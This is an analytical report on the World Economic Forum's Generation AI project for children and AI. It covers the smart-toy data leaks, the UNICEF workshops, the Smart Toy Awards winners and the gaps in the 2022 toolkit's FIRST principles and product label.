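# The World Economic Forum's Generation AI project and its Artificial Intelligence for Children toolkit

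## How the Generation AI project began and what its workshops proposed

The World Economic Forum began the Generation AI project in 2018 with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and other partners to set standards for the artificial intelligence (AI) that children use. The project produced a series of expert workshops, the Smart Toy Awards of 2021 and 2022, and *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a toolkit for companies and parents that the World Economic Forum (2022) released on 29 March 2022. All of the guidance was voluntary and no authority enforced it, so it is uncertain how much it could change.

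The Forum is a Geneva-based organisation, funded mostly by its member companies, that brings together business, governments and civil society. It cannot make laws. Its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, which works on the governance of new technologies, hosted workshops for Generation AI. The project's first subject was smart toys, which have sensors, software or a network connection and respond to the child. Only some of them use AI. A doll that sends a child's speech to a server and plays back a reply is a smart toy, and so is a stuffed bear that only passes on messages from a phone.

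### Three toys that caused alarm

Mattel's Hello Barbie went on sale in 2015. When a child pushed the button on its belt, the doll recorded the conversation and uploaded it to servers run by Mattel's partner ToyTalk, where software prepared an answer (Taylor and Michael, *Hello Barbie, hello hackers*, 2015). That December, *Hello Barbie Doll Vulnerable to Hackers* (Hackett, 2015) reported that security researchers had found flaws in the accompanying app that could let outsiders eavesdrop on the traffic. ToyTalk had also used outdated encryption. According to Gizmodo, the research firm Bluebox Labs told the company about the flaws, and ToyTalk reportedly patched them. IFLScience's *Your Barbie Could Be Spying On You* noted that nobody had reported an actual interception.

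My Friend Cayla, a doll from the American company Genesis Toys, had a microphone and used a Bluetooth app to reach the internet, where it exchanged data with an outside voice-recognition company to answer questions (Snopes, 2017). On 17 February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced a ban under section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers objects that pass for something else and are particularly suited to intercepting private speech unnoticed. The agency warned that the maker could advertise to the child through such a toy, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the Bluetooth link lacked protection. It planned no proceedings against parents, though *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017) reported that it wanted them to get rid of the doll. The ban was quick and binding, but it rested on a law about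 hidden surveillance devices, which did not address the quality of a toy's conversation.

CloudPets were stuffed animals that let parents and children exchange recorded messages through a phone app. The security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the maker, Spiral Toys, had left a database open to the internet without a password (Hunt, in *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*). It held 821,296 user records and references to 2,182,337 voice recordings. The recordings were stored separately on Amazon, where anyone who knew a file's address could download it. The company also accepted passwords as short as one letter, so an intruder could guess the passwords to many accounts. People tried at least four times around the turn of 2017 to warn the company or its hosting provider, but nobody answered. In January intruders deleted the databases and left ransom demands. Hunt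 found no sign that the company had told the families.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI and machine learning, took up these cases. BOLD introduces her as a former judge and the world's first AI ethics officer. In a question-and-answer article for the Forum, which Low (2019) reposted in *Generation AI*, she started with Cayla but raised questions well beyond leaks. She asked who decides what the toy tells a child, and whether those values match the parents'. She also asked whether it is advertising if a doll says it is cold and the child asks for a coat for it, and whether the company has to report it if a child confides in the toy about abuse or thoughts of suicide. She described a planned Forum project in which regulators, who now fine companies after something has gone wrong, would certify algorithms as fit for purpose. She acknowledged that the AI in such a toy changes with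 each interaction, so a certificate may no longer describe the product accurately.

### The first two workshops, 2018

The project's legal basis was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the United Nations treaty on what states owe to children. Article 16 protects children's privacy, and Article 12 gives them the right to be heard in matters that concern them. At the Internet Governance Forum session *Children and AI* (2018), Jennie Bernstein of UNICEF named the ideas that run through the treaty: respect for the child's views, non-discrimination, survival and development, dignity and the child's best interests. She called the treaty a public-sector mandate with mechanisms to make states act on it, and asked whose duty it is to step in on smart toys. The question matters because the treaty binds governments and affects toymakers only through the laws and policies those governments adopt.

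The first workshop, in May 2018, dealt with smart toys and home devices. Kochi, Bernstein and Ghei (2018), in *Generation AI*, their account for UNICEF, listed the five solutions that the group found most compelling:

- Companies should return a child's data to the user and delete it when the child leaves the platform; the child owns the data.
- Standards bodies such as the IEEE, the international engineers' association, should develop global standards.
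- People should have a right to access the data that companies collect about them or their child.
- There should be some form of enforcement of those standards.
- The law should establish a duty of care to cover the various problems with these devices.

A legal duty of care obliges someone to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and anyone harmed by a breach can usually sue. It is the most demanding item on the list and would have suited the CloudPets case best. The Forum's AI team was to take "some of the above solutions" forward, but Kochi and her co-authors did not specify which.

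UNICEF and the Forum hosted the second workshop on 28 November 2018 at the San Francisco centre, with guests from Cisco, Salesforce, Hitachi, the British government and several universities. Students from a course at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, presented four case studies. The first examined how YouTube Kids collects data and targets content. The second examined how to protect privacy when a toy with a microphone, such as Hello Barbie, is in a child's room. The third looked at robots in education, in and out of the classroom. The fourth looked at surveillance systems that children may never notice, and how to keep those systems from discriminating.

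The participants then imagined newspaper headlines from 2020, both hopeful and grim, and worked back from them to projects. "Young adult loses job over conversation made as a child" was among those that led to a plan for a set of simple icons, which would let children and families see at a glance which parts of an AI product touch on their rights. In another headline, all search engines delivered only accurate information. Participants argued over it a good deal, but it led to the idea of a child-rights rating tool, which would score content and platforms against global standards for child-friendliness and publish the scores to give companies a reason to improve.

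The most technical idea concerned recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or article. Companies usually tune it to increase clicks or viewing time, which tends to give children more of whatever they clicked before. The workshop proposed tuning it for curiosity, active engagement or learning. A neutral body such as UNICEF would first bring together developmental psychologists, computer scientists and companies with suitable data. They would agree on what to optimise and how to measure it, then build the algorithms and test whether children benefited. Companies could adopt these algorithms in place of their usual ones, perhaps with a seal of approval. The proposal depends on a good measure, because curiosity is harder to count than clicks and a poor measure of it could steer children just as narrowly. Kochi and her co-authors left the definition of that measure to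 later work.

The participants also discussed new laws to bring the Convention up to date for AI, rules requiring representative training data, and an independent party to assess how companies treat children's rights. All of these remained questions or proposed work streams.

### The 2019 workshop and the division of labour

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) joined for the workshop in San Francisco on 6 and 7 May 2019, and the emphasis shifted from toys to inequality. *AI & Society workshop explores the risks of AI on children* (Davidson, 2019) lists UNICEF, LEGO, YouTube Kids and the MIT Media Lab among the participants. Candice Odgers, the developmental psychologist who led the CIFAR team, wanted to know how algorithms weigh a family's past viewing, purchases and postal code, since children from different neighbourhoods may be shown different and less suitable material.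 Her colleague Anna Goldenberg pointed out that children cannot consent to much of what happens to them online and must live with other people's decisions.

The organisers planned to produce policy guidelines for governments and a governance charter for companies. The World Economic Forum published *Generation AI: Establishing Global Standards for Children and AI* on 11 September 2019. CIFAR then continued separately. Its *AI & Society Workshops* records another Generation AI meeting in Toronto that October, on wearable devices and mental health. The only outcome it lists for the San Francisco meeting is a *New York Times* article on parents' worries about phones.

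UNICEF took over the guidelines for governments. In June 2019 it gathered more than 60 experts in New York to begin a two-year effort with the government of Finland and the IEEE Standards Association. Vosloo (2019), in *#ai4children workshop recap*, also listed the Forum as a collaborator. The session report of the Internet Governance Forum (2019) also named UNICEF as the lead and gave June 2020 as the date for a draft.

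The draft came out that September. UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) drew on consultations with over 200 specialists from 39 countries in five workshops, and almost 250 children in nine more. It set nine requirements for governments and businesses, among them privacy, safety, fairness and inclusion. The World Economic Forum's *Our children are growing up with AI* (2022) describes UNICEF as working closely with the Forum to develop the guidance. The draft credits Firth-Butterfield and her Forum colleagues Eddan Katz and Seth Bergeson as members of an expert advisory board, but its four authors came from UNICEF, Umeå University and the Dutch organisation ALLAI.

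UNICEF published version 2 of the guidance in 2021, along with case studies from governments and companies that had tried it. The current edition is version 3, *Guidance on AI and children*, which the UN telecommunications agency ITU dates to December 2025. It has ten requirements and new material on generative AI and AI companions. UNICEF's Steven Vosloo told the Saudi Gazette that Scotland had officially adopted the voluntary guidance in its AI strategy, partly because Scotland had decided to write the Convention into its own law.

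The Forum kept the work on companies, which became the awards and the toolkit. By February 2021 Bergeson was leading Generation AI as a fellow from the consultancy PwC, and Children and Screens still listed him with posts at both organisations in May 2022. The Innovator's *Is Your Company Ready For Generation AI?* names PwC, LEGO, Salesforce and Dell Technologies as the key private partners. MIT and Berkeley also took part, as did an AI Youth Council of young people from six countries and the Forum's affiliated centre in the United Arab Emirates. That centre, a joint venture with the Dubai Future Foundation, joined because it saw no clear regulations on children's use of AI, according to the foundation's *Smart Toys and Accessibility* (2021).

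Bergeson argued to executives that trusted technology for children would give a company an advantage over its competitors. The Forum planned to publish its guidelines in June 2021, but they appeared nine months later, as the toolkit.

### What survived of the five proposals

The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* largely keeps the workshop's proposal on data deletion. It describes letting users opt out at any time and have their data removed or erased as good practice, but doesn't include the 2018 idea that the child owns the data and gets it back. The Forum's *Why AI companies should develop child-friendly toys and how to incentivize them* (2022) takes up the proposal for global standards by recommending an IEEE standard for age-appropriate digital services, so toymakers now had the kind of document the workshop wanted, if they chose to use it.

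Access to data, previously described as a right, appears in the same article only as an example of good practice. The article cites ToyTalk, the company behind Hello Barbie's conversations, because it let parents access and delete the recordings in its cloud account. That is a decent practice, but a company can withdraw it unless the law requires it.

Enforcement fared worse in the toolkit. The World Economic Forum's *C-suite and corporate decision-makers' checklist*, its advice to executives, recommends that companies commit to "internal and, if possible, external AI oversight". The checklist's first step is to know one's legal duties, but the documents it recommends for this are the IEEE's code of ethics, UNICEF's guidance and the Forum's own advice, none of which is law. The Forum's *Product Team Guidelines* describes the duty of care in terms of "ethical obligations" and "moral duties",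 over which a parent cannot sue.

The proposals that a company can carry out by itself survived in some form, but the two that need a legislature or a regulator did not. The most likely explanation is that the Forum cannot pass laws and wrote the toolkit with companies that such laws would bind. Its people knew about regulation. The musician will.i.am, who chaired the judges of the 2021 awards, explicitly called for it, as Tedeneke (2021) reported in *Smart Toy Awards announce AI-powered toy winners*. The 2022 article on child-friendly toys reviews European and American laws, then argues that these may do little to encourage products that help children develop, and that companies that voluntarily adopt child-centred governance will win over parents.

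This is a reasonable case for adding incentives to law. Incentives work on companies with a reputation to protect, but by Hunt's account Spiral Toys had lost more than 99 per cent of its peak market value and was not reading its email. No badge or competitive advantage would have led it to secure its database. UNICEF has since moved closer to what the workshop asked for in 2018. The first of its ten requirements in version 3 is to ensure "regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance", a subject that did not appear in any of the nine headings of 2020. This is still a recommendation and has force only where a government acts on it.

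## The Smart Toy Awards of 2021 and 2022

The Forum used the Smart Toy Awards to give companies a reason to follow its advice. A winner could advertise the prize, and Firth-Butterfield hoped that other toymakers would treat the winners as "a beacon" and adopt the judging criteria in their own designs. The Forum opened the first competition in February 2021, more than a year before the toolkit came out, so toymakers saw the criteria before the guidelines.

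### The 2021 competition

Forty-seven companies from 20 countries entered. Children tried out the shortlisted toys, and a committee of specialists, with will.i.am in the chair, assessed them. Henrietta Fore, then head of UNICEF, was one of the judges, and so was Ron Dahl, a paediatrician who directs the Institute of Human Development at Berkeley. Tedeneke gives the four criteria and the questions that went with them:

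- **Data privacy and cybersecurity:** How does the toy protect the data of children and other users?
- **Accessibility:** How does it serve children with physical, mental or learning disabilities, neurodivergent children, and children from other cultures or who speak languages other than English?
- **Use of AI and transparency:** How does it use AI innovatively, how do the benefits outweigh the potential risks, and how does the company explain the AI to children and parents?
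- **Age appropriateness and healthy play:** How does it suit the child's age and stage of development, and how does it promote healthy play?

These questions are open-ended, with no passing score. A company can write a good answer to the first and still, like CloudPets, have a database without a password.

The Forum announced eight winners at an online ceremony on 22 May 2021:

| Winner | Category | What it does |
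|---|---|---|
| intelino Smart Train | Creative Play | Toy train that children program with coloured tiles on the track or through an app |
| Twin Science Autonomous Vehicle Kit | Creative Play | Kit of sensors, cameras and motors for building a self-driving car |
| LEGO VIDIYO | Innovation | Augmented-reality app for making music videos with LEGO figures |
| Leka Alpha | Accessibility | Robot that plays learning games with autistic children and others with special needs |
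| PlayShifu Plugo | Educational | Physical game pieces that work with a tablet to teach reading, maths and problem-solving |
| ROYBI Robot | Smart Companion | Talking robot that makes up personalised lessons in languages, science and maths |
| CoderMindz | Youth Entrepreneur | Board game that teaches the basic ideas of AI and coding |
| LuxAI QTrobot | Smart Toy for Children with Disabilities | Robot that practises social and emotional skills with autistic children |

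The Forum named seven finalists before the ceremony, in an article that ThePrint reprinted, and all seven won. The children and judges may have chosen from a longer list, but the Forum doesn't appear to have published one or explained how much the children's opinions counted.

CoderMindz, a board game invented by a 16-year-old, teaches children about AI by having them "train" their pieces to find a way across the board. It is the odd one out in a competition that was supposed to reward responsible AI-powered toys, because nothing in the Forum's description suggests that the game itself uses AI. It therefore had no privacy problem to solve and no algorithm to explain.

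QTrobot, the eighth winner, entered through a separate contest in the United Arab Emirates for toys that help children aged three to eight with disabilities. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Smart Toys Competition* (2021) invited companies with a new concept or an early prototype. The organisers planned to interview ten companies and nominate three for the Forum's award. Their four main criteria, which differed from the Forum's, were the use of AI, interactivity, the connection between physical and digital play, and educational or therapeutic value. None dealt with privacy, although the organisers called the protection of children's data a focus of the contest. They expected an ethical smart toy to come with a clear statement of how it collects and shares personal data, and their evaluation guide included a question on data security. Every entrant also had to supply a statement on AI ethics.

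### The 2022 competition in Dubai

The Dubai Future Foundation co-hosted the second edition with the Forum. The Foundation's *C4IR UAE Launches the 2nd Smart Toys Competition* (2022) stated that there would be seven winners and set a deadline of 31 August. The 43 applicants came from 20 countries according to the announcement of the winners, and from 19 according to the Foundation's *Smart Toy Awards 2022 Outcomes Report* (2023).

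The finalists' toys then spent four days at the Museum of the Future in Dubai, where pupils from local schools and young tourists played with them. Parents also took part, and the families gave the organisers feedback. A test like this can show whether children enjoy and understand a toy, but not where the toy sends their data.

That part was up to the judges. The Dubai Future Foundation lists will.i.am, Firth-Butterfield and Dahl among the panel and its advisers, along with Australia's eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, a barrister, the heads of two advocacy groups and a member of the AI Youth Council. They worked from the toolkit's FIRST principles, which require AI for children to be Fair, Inclusive, Responsible, Safe and Transparent. The table pairs each principle with its closest counterpart from 2021:

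| 2021 criterion | 2022 principle | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | Safe | Users should be able to opt out and have their data erased |
| Accessibility | Inclusive | Companies must test with a wide range of users; neurodiversity and language are no longer named |
| Use of AI and transparency | Transparent | Companies should explain the AI in plain words, admit its limits and invite audits; innovation and the weighing of benefits against risks are gone |
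| Age appropriateness and healthy play | Responsible | The toy must draw on current learning science |
| No counterpart | Fair | The company's culture and processes must deal with ethics and bias in its AI models |

The new criteria were more specific and required more of the company behind the toy. Because the toolkit had come out in March, applicants had five months to read what the judges would look for. However, a judge can hardly assess a company's culture from a toy on a museum table. The principles also did not require a toy to use AI inventively, or at all, so a toy with very little AI could do well.

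### How four of the winners protected privacy

The awards went to Moflin (Most Innovative), Kumiita (Creative Play), Karbo (Educational), Smart Teddy (Smart Companion), the Avishkaar Robotics PRO Kit (Robotics) and KaiBot (Learn to Code). For most of these toys, the argument in the outcomes report that they protect privacy is based on what they cannot do.

Moflin is a palm-sized robot pet from the Japanese company Vanguard Industries. Its software learns from sensor data about how the owner treats it, without human labelling, so each Moflin develops its own personality. The learning happens inside the robot, which has no internet connection and uploads no images or voices, though the company can send it software updates through a phone by Bluetooth. Of the four, Moflin comes closest to what the awards were for, because its AI learns from a child without sending what it learns elsewhere. There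 is less evidence for its benefits. The Dubai Future Foundation writes that living with such a robot "is believed to" calm children and steady their emotions, as a pet might, but cites no study, even though learning science was one of the criteria.

Kumiita, from Japan's ICON Corp., is for children aged seven months and up. The child lays out picture panels in a row, and a small robot drives over them, reads invisible data printed on each one and carries out the command. The organisers consider it safe from cyber-attacks and malicious content because it needs no Wi-Fi, tablet or computer, which is plausible. The report does not mention any AI in Kumiita, so the principle of fairness, which concerns bias in AI models, does not apply.

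The Chinese robot Karbo has a camera. Children aged six to ten stick patterned tags onto a tape, the camera scans the tape, and image-recognition software in the robot turns the tags into movements. The robot works offline, and the Foundation states that the robot neither captures nor analyses images of the children or their surroundings. This is a weaker safeguard than having no camera, because it depends on what the software does with the pictures. A laboratory could check that, but the outcomes report does not mention one doing so.

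Smart Teddy, a plush bear for children aged two to five from the American company Mishka AI, has no microphone or camera. Children press buttons in its paws to hear stories and facts, while parents manage the library and daily reminders through an app. The bear receives new content over Wi-Fi but stores personal data on the device, where company employees cannot access it. Its main use of AI, matching content to a child's preferences, age and skills, did not exist yet when the bear won the prize. In November 2023, a year later, the organisers still described the company as "preparing to launch" the feature, which parents would have to switch on. The judges had approved the bear before it had the feature that would raise the most questions, since matching content to a child requires information about that child. Firth-Butterfield had warned in 2019 that an AI toy can change after someone certifies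 it. The prize announcements don't mention reassessing toys after updates.

The remaining two were coding toys. KaiBot lets a child play under an emoji and a hat instead of a name. The Avishkaar kit, for ages 10 to 15, requires accounts, and the company asks parents and children to consent to the data it collects.

Going by the organisers' descriptions, none of the six held a conversation with a child. Leaving out the microphone is probably the best privacy measure a toymaker can take, and an award is a useful way to tell parents so. But such an award gives no guidance to a company that wants to make a talking toy, and Firth-Butterfield's hardest questions, about what a toy should tell a child and what it should do when a child confesses something, never came up. They were most likely to come up in the "Smart Speakers for Kids" category, which was in the call for entries but had no announced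 winner.

The Dubai Future Foundation acknowledged this gap in the outcomes report. It wrote that generative AI could manipulate children's thinking or give them false information, and that toys had no standards for this. It wanted rigorous testing, certification and continued monitoring. The same report presents the FIRST principles as suitable for generative AI, but the lack of standards it describes suggests that they were only a start.

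### Partners, judges and missing scores

The Innovator named LEGO as one of the Forum's key partners in Generation AI, and three months later LEGO's VIDIYO won the prize for innovation. Other winners may also have worked with the Forum. In its announcement of the 2022 winners, the Dubai Future Foundation wrote that the first competition had rewarded companies that developed ethical AI and had also "supported the World Economic Forum in developing governance criteria for smart toys". The Foundation evidently intended this as praise, but it also means that at least some winners had helped to write the criteria they were judged by.

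This doesn't prove favouritism, since LEGO has long experience with children's products and may have won on merit. *Smart Toy Awards* (Di Caro, 2021) lists ten speakers for the 2021 ceremony, several of them judges and none from LEGO. But a company that helps draft the criteria knows better than its rivals what the judges want, and outsiders can't rule out an advantage without seeing the rules and the scores.

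Neither organiser appears to have published a rule on conflicts of interest. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Smart Toys Competition* (2021) contains official rules for the contest in the Emirates only. These rules list the five organisations that supplied the judges, including the Forum, but do not cover conflicts, though the separate terms and conditions may. The Connected Product Awards (2025), a commercial competition, have a one-sentence rule barring judges from decisions in which they have a vested interest.

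No scores or security tests seem to be public for either year. The outcomes report refers to a "comprehensive assessment" of the contenders but gives no method, ranking or reason why one toy beat another. Its privacy details read like the makers' own descriptions, and it does not state whether anyone tried to hack a toy.

The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the security firm 7ASecurity to hack ten popular connected toys, and the firm found widespread weaknesses that could let someone spy on families or change what children hear. One of the ten was Plugo Count, from the PlayShifu line that won in 2021. Mozilla's summary gives results only for the group, so we can't tell from it whether Plugo Count failed. Still, the project shows that an outside firm could have run this kind of test on the finalists.

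Just before the 2022 ceremony, Consumers International, one of the organisations on that year's panel, published *Unsafe smart toys are no fun way to play*, which called for mandatory third-party assessment of smart toys before they go on sale. The organisation added that it did not endorse any of the products or companies under review. The Dubai Future Foundation printed a similar disclaimer, on its own behalf and the Forum's, in the 2021 report that presents QTrobot as a winner.

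Winners received a badge for their websites. The World Economic Forum wrote that they could also use it on their products, where it might help parents understand what responsible AI looks like in a toy. Parents who see the badge will surely take it as an endorsement, and they have no way to know that nobody has published a security test to support it.

### What became of the winners

LEGO paused the roll-out of VIDIYO in July 2021, two months after the award, according to the company statement in Brickset's *VIDIYO officially discontinued*. The Brick Blogger's *LEGO VIDIYO sets discontinued, app still supported* (2022) reports that LEGO discontinued the physical products from 31 January 2022 and promised two more years of support for the app. In its statement, LEGO gave commercial reasons, including the need for a sustainable business, and did not mention privacy or safety. It ended support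 for the app in January 2024. Families kept the bricks and figures but could no longer count on the augmented reality for which VIDIYO had won. The four award criteria of 2021 did not cover how long a company would keep its toy working.

ROYBI did more to publicise its prize. Four days after the ceremony, it told customers in a press release that the winner had to comply with guidelines for safe and responsible AI (ROYBI, 2021). The same release promoted the robot's "voice, face, and emotion AI". The app was still available in Apple's App Store in April 2026, with a copyright date of 2022. ROYBI advertises a high-definition camera there, along with recordings of a child's lessons and software that recognises whether the child is happy or sad. Parents have sensible controls, since they can turn the camera off or cover it, but the robot gathers far more data about a child than any of the 2022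 winners described above. The published results don't show how the judges weighed this data collection against the robot's teaching.

The company moved towards virtual worlds. In January 2023, it announced RoybiVerse, an online learning platform (ROYBI, 2023). Podim's undated speaker profile, *Elnaz Sarraf*, still presents the founder as chief executive and cites the Forum's recognition.

Fairplay, an American child-safety advocacy group, came to the opposite judgement from the Forum's panel. Its 2025 advisory, *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, urged families not to buy AI toys that Christmas season and gave Roybi as an example. The advisory also named a "Smart Teddy", which may or may not be Mishka AI's bear.

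QTrobot's maker was to pilot the robot with organisations in the Emirates, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Centre for the 4IR UAE announces LuxAI winner of Smart Toys Competition* (2021). No results of the pilot appear to have been published.

The Forum planned the awards as an annual event, but there seems to have been no third edition, and the November 2023 outcomes report did not announce one. The last ceremony took place on 20 November 2022, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the judges never had to decide whether to give a badge to a toy built on that kind of chatbot.

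## What the 2022 toolkit asks of companies and parents

The 2022 judges took their criteria from *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, the toolkit the Forum published that March, nine months later than planned. When The Innovator reported on the project in February 2021, the Forum intended to write separate guidelines for executives, product developers and families, and was asking companies, non-profits and academics to help develop and test the tools.

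According to the World Economic Forum, a team of young people, technologists, academics and business leaders produced the toolkit. Aimee Roundtree, a professor in the English department at Texas State University, was a lead author, according to San Marcos Corridor News' *Artificial Intelligence toolkit seeks to provide guidance on ethical AI*. PwC, the consultancy that had lent Bergeson to the Forum, also worked on the toolkit, which may be why much of it reads like management advice.

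The toolkit consists of a checklist for executives, guidelines for product teams, an AI labelling system and a guide for parents and guardians. It covers toys, video games, smart speakers, social media and educational software. Each part relies on the one before it. Executives provide the money and staff, the product team builds and labels the product, and parents read the label before they buy.

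### The executives' five steps

The World Economic Forum recommends that executives:

1. learn their legal duties, commit to oversight of their AI, and report publicly and in simple language on how they comply;
2. build a diverse team and work with non-profits and universities to get expertise that the company lacks;
3. train the team, give it time and tools, and talk openly about unintended consequences and worst cases;
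4. offer their expertise to the people who write regulations, standards and guidance;
5. support efforts to label products, and label their own.

For the second step, the Forum lists eight kinds of specialist, including ethicists, psychologists and data scientists. Unlike large companies, start-ups can't hire them all and would need to know which ones matter most for their product, but the checklist does not rank them.

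The fourth step could help or hurt children. Regulators need to know how these products work, and the companies that build them know best. But a company that helps write a rule will prefer one it already meets, a problem the Smart Toy Awards also had.

### What the FIRST principles require

The Forum gives its reasons for each principle in the product team guidelines. *Exploring AI labeling for children's products*, by ajitjaokar, lists the practical measures, and SoapBox Labs' *The World Economic Forum's New AI and Children Toolkit* (2022) summarizes them by principle. SoapBox Labs sells speech recognition for children, so it had an interest in the subject.

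Across all five principles, the toolkit asks companies to build AI specifically for children instead of adapting products made for adults, and to reduce harm even if the product can do less as a result. For a talking toy, this could mean giving up open-ended conversation if the company can't make it safe.

**Fair.** The World Economic Forum says that anyone who collects data or sells a product has a duty to be honest and avoid harm, and that the duty is greater when the users are children. The main harm is bias. Speech recognition trained mostly on adults with one accent, for example, will misunderstand some children more often than others, and those children will get worse answers from the same toy. Companies should assume that their AI is biased and look for bias in its training, its output and the feedback it receives. They should also keep analysing threats such as breaches of consent.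 SoapBox Labs adds that companies should comply with the European Union's data protection regulation, the American law on children's online privacy and Britain's design code for children's services, which apply regardless of the toolkit to the companies they cover.

To make products **inclusive**, the toolkit asks companies to recruit a wide range of test users and advisers and to actively look for the moments when a design shuts somebody out. Children who can't use a product may decide that something is wrong with them, which the Forum warns can harm their confidence and development. Adults usually understand that accessibility costs money or that the maker had other customers in mind. The guidelines keep the broad definition of accessibility from the 2021 awards, which the 2022 criteria shortened.

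**Responsible.** A product team should first consider that it may lack the skills to judge the risks to children. The toolkit warns against treating children as "small, silly adults", which leads to products that don't suit their stage of development. A young child may not understand what it means to share data or talk to a stranger online. The team should design for a particular age, draw on current learning science, consult specialists in law and child development, and explain the privacy and security risks more often than seems necessary. It should also "build conviction" about how the AI behaves and how it might adapt as the child develops. This advice comes closest to addressing what a toy tells a child, but it does not specify how much testing would justify that conviction.

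The Forum's argument for making products **safe** is partly biological. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and control impulses, is still developing in children. They are worse than adults at predicting consequences and noticing manipulation, and they may have no interest in limiting their own screen time or purchases. The product team should therefore share responsibility with parents. It should protect the data, study how people might misuse the product and plan a response, and write a security plan that covers emotional and cognitive safety as well as physical safety. Doing this would have required Spiral Toys to consider what a stranger could do with a child's recorded message. Companies should also expect overuse and build in ways to curb it, though this goes against the financial interest of any company that earns more the longer children play.

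**Transparent.** Most of the specific measures are here. Companies should:

- write terms of use that a reader without technical knowledge can understand;
- disclose any recognition of faces or emotions, and how they manage that data;
- state the age group, the setting in which children should use the product, and the regions whose privacy laws it follows;
- make the more secure options the default, and let guardians switch on advanced features after reading the terms for those features;
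- alert guardians to a risk during use, so that they can step in.

Secure defaults are probably the most valuable item on the list because they protect children whose parents never open the settings. Alerts are harder to get right. Parents should know at once if a stranger contacts their child through a toy, but if a child tells the toy that a parent hits her, alerting that parent could put her in more danger. Firth-Butterfield raised the problem of such disclosures in 2019, and a general instruction to alert guardians does not solve it.

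### The label, filled in for a talking bear

The AI labelling system resembles the icons proposed at the November 2018 workshop. The World Economic Forum compares the label to the nutritional information on food. It wants the label to appear on the packaging of every AI product and online, where buyers can find it through a QR code. Companies can choose whether to adopt it.

SoapBox Labs lists six kinds of information: age range, accessibility, sensors (cameras and microphones), networks (whether children can socialise with other users through the product), use of AI and use of data. According to the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, the QR code would also show whether the product recognises faces or voices.

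Suppose a company sells a talking bear called Bruno. When a child squeezes its paw and speaks, the bear sends the recording over the family's Wi-Fi to a cloud service. Software there turns the speech into text, and a large language model, a system that composes text of its own, writes the reply that the bear speaks aloud. An honest label might contain these entries:

| Heading | Entry for Bruno |
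|---|---|
| Age | 4 to 8 |
| Accessibility | English only; the child must be able to hear and speak |
| Sensors | Microphone, on while the child squeezes the paw; no camera |
| Networks | No contact with other users |
| Use of AI | Recognises speech and composes answers; does not recognise faces or emotions |
| Use of data | Sends recordings to a cloud service, which keeps them for 30 days; parents can delete them in an app |

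In half a minute, a parent learns from this that the bear has a microphone, that it sends the child's voice outside the house, and that a company keeps the recordings for a month. The parent could use those facts to choose between Bruno and Smart Teddy, the 2022 winner without a microphone. A family whose child speaks only Spanish would know not to buy Bruno.

Bruno needs the internet for every sentence, but a parent who reads "no contact with other users" in the fourth line, under "networks", could easily conclude that the bear works offline. The correction comes two lines further down, under the use of data.

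The label also has no heading for security. The maker of CloudPets could have filled in all six lines truthfully, disclosing the microphone, the app and the messages stored online, without telling parents that its database had no password. Parents also can't learn from the label how long a company will keep a toy's service running, and without it Bruno is an ordinary stuffed bear.

Most importantly, the label doesn't tell parents what Bruno will say. "Composes answers" could describe a bear that makes up bedtime stories or one that explains how to light a match. Parents can't see which subjects the bear avoids, whether it begs the child to keep playing or whether it recommends things to buy. Some AI toys also remember earlier conversations and simulate friendship, according to TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up*. Bruno's memory would belong under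 the use of data, but the label has no obvious place for simulated friendship.

A seventh heading would not easily fix this. One measurement of sugar can describe a whole batch of jam because every jar contains about the same amount, but Bruno's answers depend on what the child asks and can change overnight when the company updates the model. The company could revise the web page behind the QR code, but not the boxes it has already sold. A label could report a test result, such as how many of 1,000 scripted conversations led to an unsuitable answer. Somebody would have to write the script, decide what is unsuitable for a four-year-old and repeat the test after each update.

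The guide for parents does not fill the gap. In it, the World Economic Forum explains that AI products collect information through sensors, interpret it with algorithms, and make predictions and suggestions. It says that a product can helpfully recommend content but may also collect information that people don't want it to keep. This description fits a video app better than a toy bear that generates its own sentences.

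The World Economic Forum states in the toolkit's introduction that parents and other adults have a responsibility to "carefully select ethically designed AI products". The guide supplements a label that "may" come with the product. Without a label, parents have to search a privacy policy for the same facts, and even with one, they have to trust that the company's information is accurate.

### What an outsider could check

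A tester who bought Bruno in a shop could check many of the Transparent measures in an afternoon. She could set up the bear and see which options were on by default. She could read the terms of use, open the bear to look for a camera, and say something alarming to see whether the parent's phone received an alert. She could also record the Wi-Fi traffic to see which servers the bear contacted, though encryption would probably hide what it sent them.

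Deletion would be harder, because she could erase the recordings from the app but couldn't tell whether the cloud service had kept a copy.

To check much of the rest, she would need company records showing which children tried the bear, who sat on the advisory council and whether anybody had planned for misuse. An auditor could confirm that this work was done but would struggle to judge whether it was good enough. The measures set no minimum, so a company that tested its bear on a dozen varied children could claim to have met the same requirement as one that tested it on a thousand.

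The Forum could have been more precise, for example about bias. An outsider can play recordings of children with different accents to the bear and count its mistakes without seeing the company's records. SoapBox Labs says that independent validation of its own speech recognition found no bias across a wide range of accents. A standard could set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups, so that a product would either pass or fail. The two summaries list no such limit among their measures.

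Other items only state an aim, such as "ongoing ethical thinking and imagination" or the Forum's hope that product teams have "internalized their responsibilities" towards children. These may be good habits, but no inspector could fail a company for lacking them. The measures that are easiest to check mostly concern what a company tells parents and how it sets up the product. The measures for what the AI says to a child are much vaguer, so Bruno could meet the checkable ones and still be a poor companion for a four-year-old.

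### Who would verify a label?

Companies fill in the AI label themselves, and the Forum's description of the labelling system does not assign anyone to verify what they enter. The toolkit recommends outside oversight and audits but does not require them.

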